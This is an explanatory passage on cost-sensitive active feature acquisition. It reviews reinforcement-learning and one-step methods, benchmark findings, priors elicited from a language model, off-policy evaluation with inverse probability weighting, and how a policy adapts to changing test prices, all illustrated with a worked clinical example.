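In *Classification with Costly Features using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2017) turn this goal into a game. Each round uses one past case and starts with all its features hidden. The program either buys a feature, for a reward of −λ times its price, or classifies the case and ends the round. A neural network learns to predict the total reward that follows each action. During training, the program usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward but sometimes tries a random one. The researchers note that different errors could carry different costs, and they suggest treating features that arrive together as a single purchase. For example, one blood sample may provide several results, so adding up their separate prices would overstate the cost.

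The clinic's example shows why learning such a policy is hard. The correct total reward is −0.354 for starting with A and −0.36 for starting with B, so the program can be sure of choosing correctly only if its predictions are accurate to within a few thousandths. Each test can be positive, negative or unbought, so the program must handle nine states of knowledge with two tests and about 3.5 billion with 20.

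#### The benchmark evidence

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on synthetic and real datasets. Three were one-step rules based on information, four used reinforcement learning, two acquired a fixed set of features for every case, and one, AACO, looked ahead without reinforcement learning by comparing each case with similar training cases. Most comparisons gave all features the same price, and the methods shared one classifier so that differences in their results came from the choice of features.

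The one-step rules were often among the best methods. Looking ahead clearly helped on a few datasets. AACO did well on those, while reinforcement learning generally did worse and its results varied a lot between runs. When every case had the same fixed budget, acquiring the same features for all of them was among the best approaches for diabetes, bank marketing and deaths in intensive care. A team should therefore try a fixed subset and a one-step rule before anything more complicated.

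To test foresight directly, Schütz and colleagues built a dataset with several blocks of features, only one of which is informative for any given case. A separate context feature identifies that block but reveals nothing about the class by itself. A one-step rule sees no benefit in buying it. The researchers proved that, with n blocks, equal prices and no noise, the one-step rule needs

13(2n + 1)/16

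purchases on average to classify every case correctly. The best policy needs 3.25 for any n above 1. With three blocks the one-step rule needs 5.69 purchases, and with the five blocks used in the experiments it needs 8.94. Of four methods whose purchases the researchers examined in detail, only one, based on reinforcement learning, consistently learned to buy the context feature, and it did not always buy it first. AACO did well without buying it at all.

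Handling prices was also difficult. In another synthetic dataset, ten features had duplicates that carried the same signal at twice the price. Only one of the four methods examined consistently avoided the duplicates at every budget. AACO considers prices when it chooses a set of features but ignores them when it decides which feature in the set to buy next. Adding a few overpriced duplicates to a dataset is therefore an easy way to test whether a policy responds to prices.

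#### Language models as a source of knowledge

Learning a policy usually takes many labelled cases. In *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*, Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026) used a language model's medical knowledge instead. They asked the language model how each measurement differs between sick and healthy patients and which measurements vary together. They then built a probability model from the answers and used a conventional algorithm to choose the order of measurements. They tested this method on 167 colon biopsies with 216 gene-expression measurements each.

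After ten measurements, choosing the order by expected information raised agreement with the probability model's final prediction from 53 to 84 per cent. But that prediction matched the clinical diagnosis in only 65 per cent of cases, so reaching it sooner did not always help. Judged against the diagnosis, the best method was 70 per cent accurate after ten randomly chosen measurements and 73 per cent after 50. Choosing the order by expected information lowered these figures by 0.5 and 7 percentage points respectively.

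Language models that classified the biopsies directly did worse than the planner at 10 to 150 measurements, with accuracies between 24 and 46 per cent. Perets and colleagues attribute this to poor planning. But random guessing should get about half of yes-or-no questions right, so something else may also have lowered accuracy, such as how the prompts presented the data. The study counted measurements but did not price them, so it does not show how well this approach would balance feature costs against error costs.

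### Judging a policy from selective records

Before a clinic adopts a new policy for ordering tests, it will want to estimate the policy's cost from past records. The benchmark by Schütz and colleagues assumes complete training data, but real records contain only the results of tests that doctors chose to order. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023) that introducing a new policy itself causes missingness shift, because it changes which patients get which tests.

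The hospital from the earlier section, where doctors order B for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, shows how misleading such records can be. Of its patients with a positive A, 144 sick and 48 healthy ones have a result for B. If a miss costs 4, an analyst who used only these 192 patients would find that B is worth nothing, because even those with a negative B have a risk of 0.25, above the threshold of 0.2, and the hospital would treat them all anyway. Across all 320 patients with a positive A, however, B is worth 0.25 per patient, more than its price of 0.20, so the analyst would be wrong to advise against it.

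The companion paper, *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings* (2023), criticizes two common shortcuts. Some researchers simulate a policy on past records and block any purchase whose result isn't on file. Without a correction, this distorts the mix of cases and purchases. Others fill in the missing results with averages, so the policy acts on results that no real test produced.

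Inverse probability weighting works better when its assumptions hold. Each patient with a result for B counts as 1 divided by the probability that a similar patient would get the test. In the hospital, a sick patient with B counts as 1/0.9 and a healthy one as 1/0.3, so the 144 sick and 48 healthy patients with results are weighted back to the original 160 and 160. This works because whether a patient gets test B depends only on the diagnosis, which is in the records. If the analyst based the weights only on A, every patient with a positive A would get the same weight and B would still look worthless.

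Von Kleist and colleagues also adapt two other kinds of estimator. One predicts the results of the new policy with a model, and the other combines such a model with weighting. In their basic form, all three estimators require values to be missing at random. Otherwise, the analyst needs additional methods for missing data.

Weighting cannot help if doctors never ordered a test for some group. If the hospital had never given B to anyone with a negative A, it would have no data on what B is worth for those patients. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) argues that the value of measurements never taken in the past can be learned only by assuming some relation between them and the data on file. The hospital could assume that B has the same error rates whether A is positive or negative, but it would be safer to order B for a small random sample of patients with a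 negative A.

#### Tests that are rare in the records

A subtler problem is that tests doctors ordered only occasionally can look less informative than they are. Suppose an analyst has ten past patients who were positive on both tests, nine of them sick. A model that initially treats every risk as equally likely would estimate the risk at 10/12, or 0.83, because ten cases are weak evidence. The entropy at that risk is 0.65 bits, compared with 0.47 at the true risk of 0.90, so the rare test appears to leave more uncertainty than it does.

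Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*, separate the two sources of this uncertainty. Some of it comes from imperfect tests and remains however many records the analyst has. The rest comes from having few records and has nothing to do with the value of the test. Their method calculates the entropy for each risk in the range that fits the data, then averages the results. For the ten patients, this gives 0.59 bits instead of 0.65. The correction is partial because having so few records still shifts the estimate towards the middle.

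On synthetic data, the correction reduced the bias and made it easier to rank policies correctly, especially when many values were missing. On records of patients at risk of sepsis, it reduced the bias but did not improve the ranking. Kobayashi and colleagues think their corrections were too imprecise to reverse the order of policies. The method assumes that doctors' orders depend only on features recorded for everyone, which the researchers took to be demographics and vital signs in the sepsis data. It also scores policies by entropy and price, so a hospital with unequal error costs would have to substitute its own costs.

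### When prices or error costs change

A learned policy can become outdated when a feature's price changes, even if the classifier is as accurate as before. If the clinic already has each patient's result for A and a miss costs 4, it should order B for everyone when B's price is below 0.12, only after a positive A when the price is between 0.12 and 0.25, and for nobody when it is higher. If the price falls from 0.20 to 0.10, continuing to order B only after a positive A costs 272 per 1,000 patients, while ordering it for everyone costs 260.

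Changes in error costs can do much more damage. Suppose the price of B stays at 0.20 but the cost of a miss rises from 4 to 19.

| What the clinic updates | Error cost | Feature cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1,080 | 64 | 1,144 |
| the threshold | 800 | 64 | 864 |
| the threshold and who gets B | 300 | 136 | 436 |

Moving the threshold saves 280, but the clinic still buys B for patients it will treat anyway. Ordering B after a negative A instead of a positive one saves another 428.

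How easily a clinic can adapt to new prices or error costs depends on the method. A one-step rule can use new prices immediately, because it recalculates the benefit of each feature for every case. It can also use new error costs if it measures benefit by error cost, but not if it measures benefit by information. On a JROC plot, a new price only moves points sideways. If the clinic has recorded how many mistakes of each kind the model makes with every subset of features, it can recalculate the error costs without running the model again. It will need the original scores if it also wants to move the threshold.

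A policy learned by reinforcement learning is harder to update than a one-step rule. In the benchmark by Schütz and colleagues, the reinforcement learning methods fixed the balance between accuracy and price during training, while the one-step rules applied it at deployment. The clinic would have to train a new policy after a substantial change in prices or error costs, even if it kept the same classifier. If it expects such changes often, a one-step rule based on error cost may be the better choice, even if a policy that looks further ahead would be slightly cheaper today.
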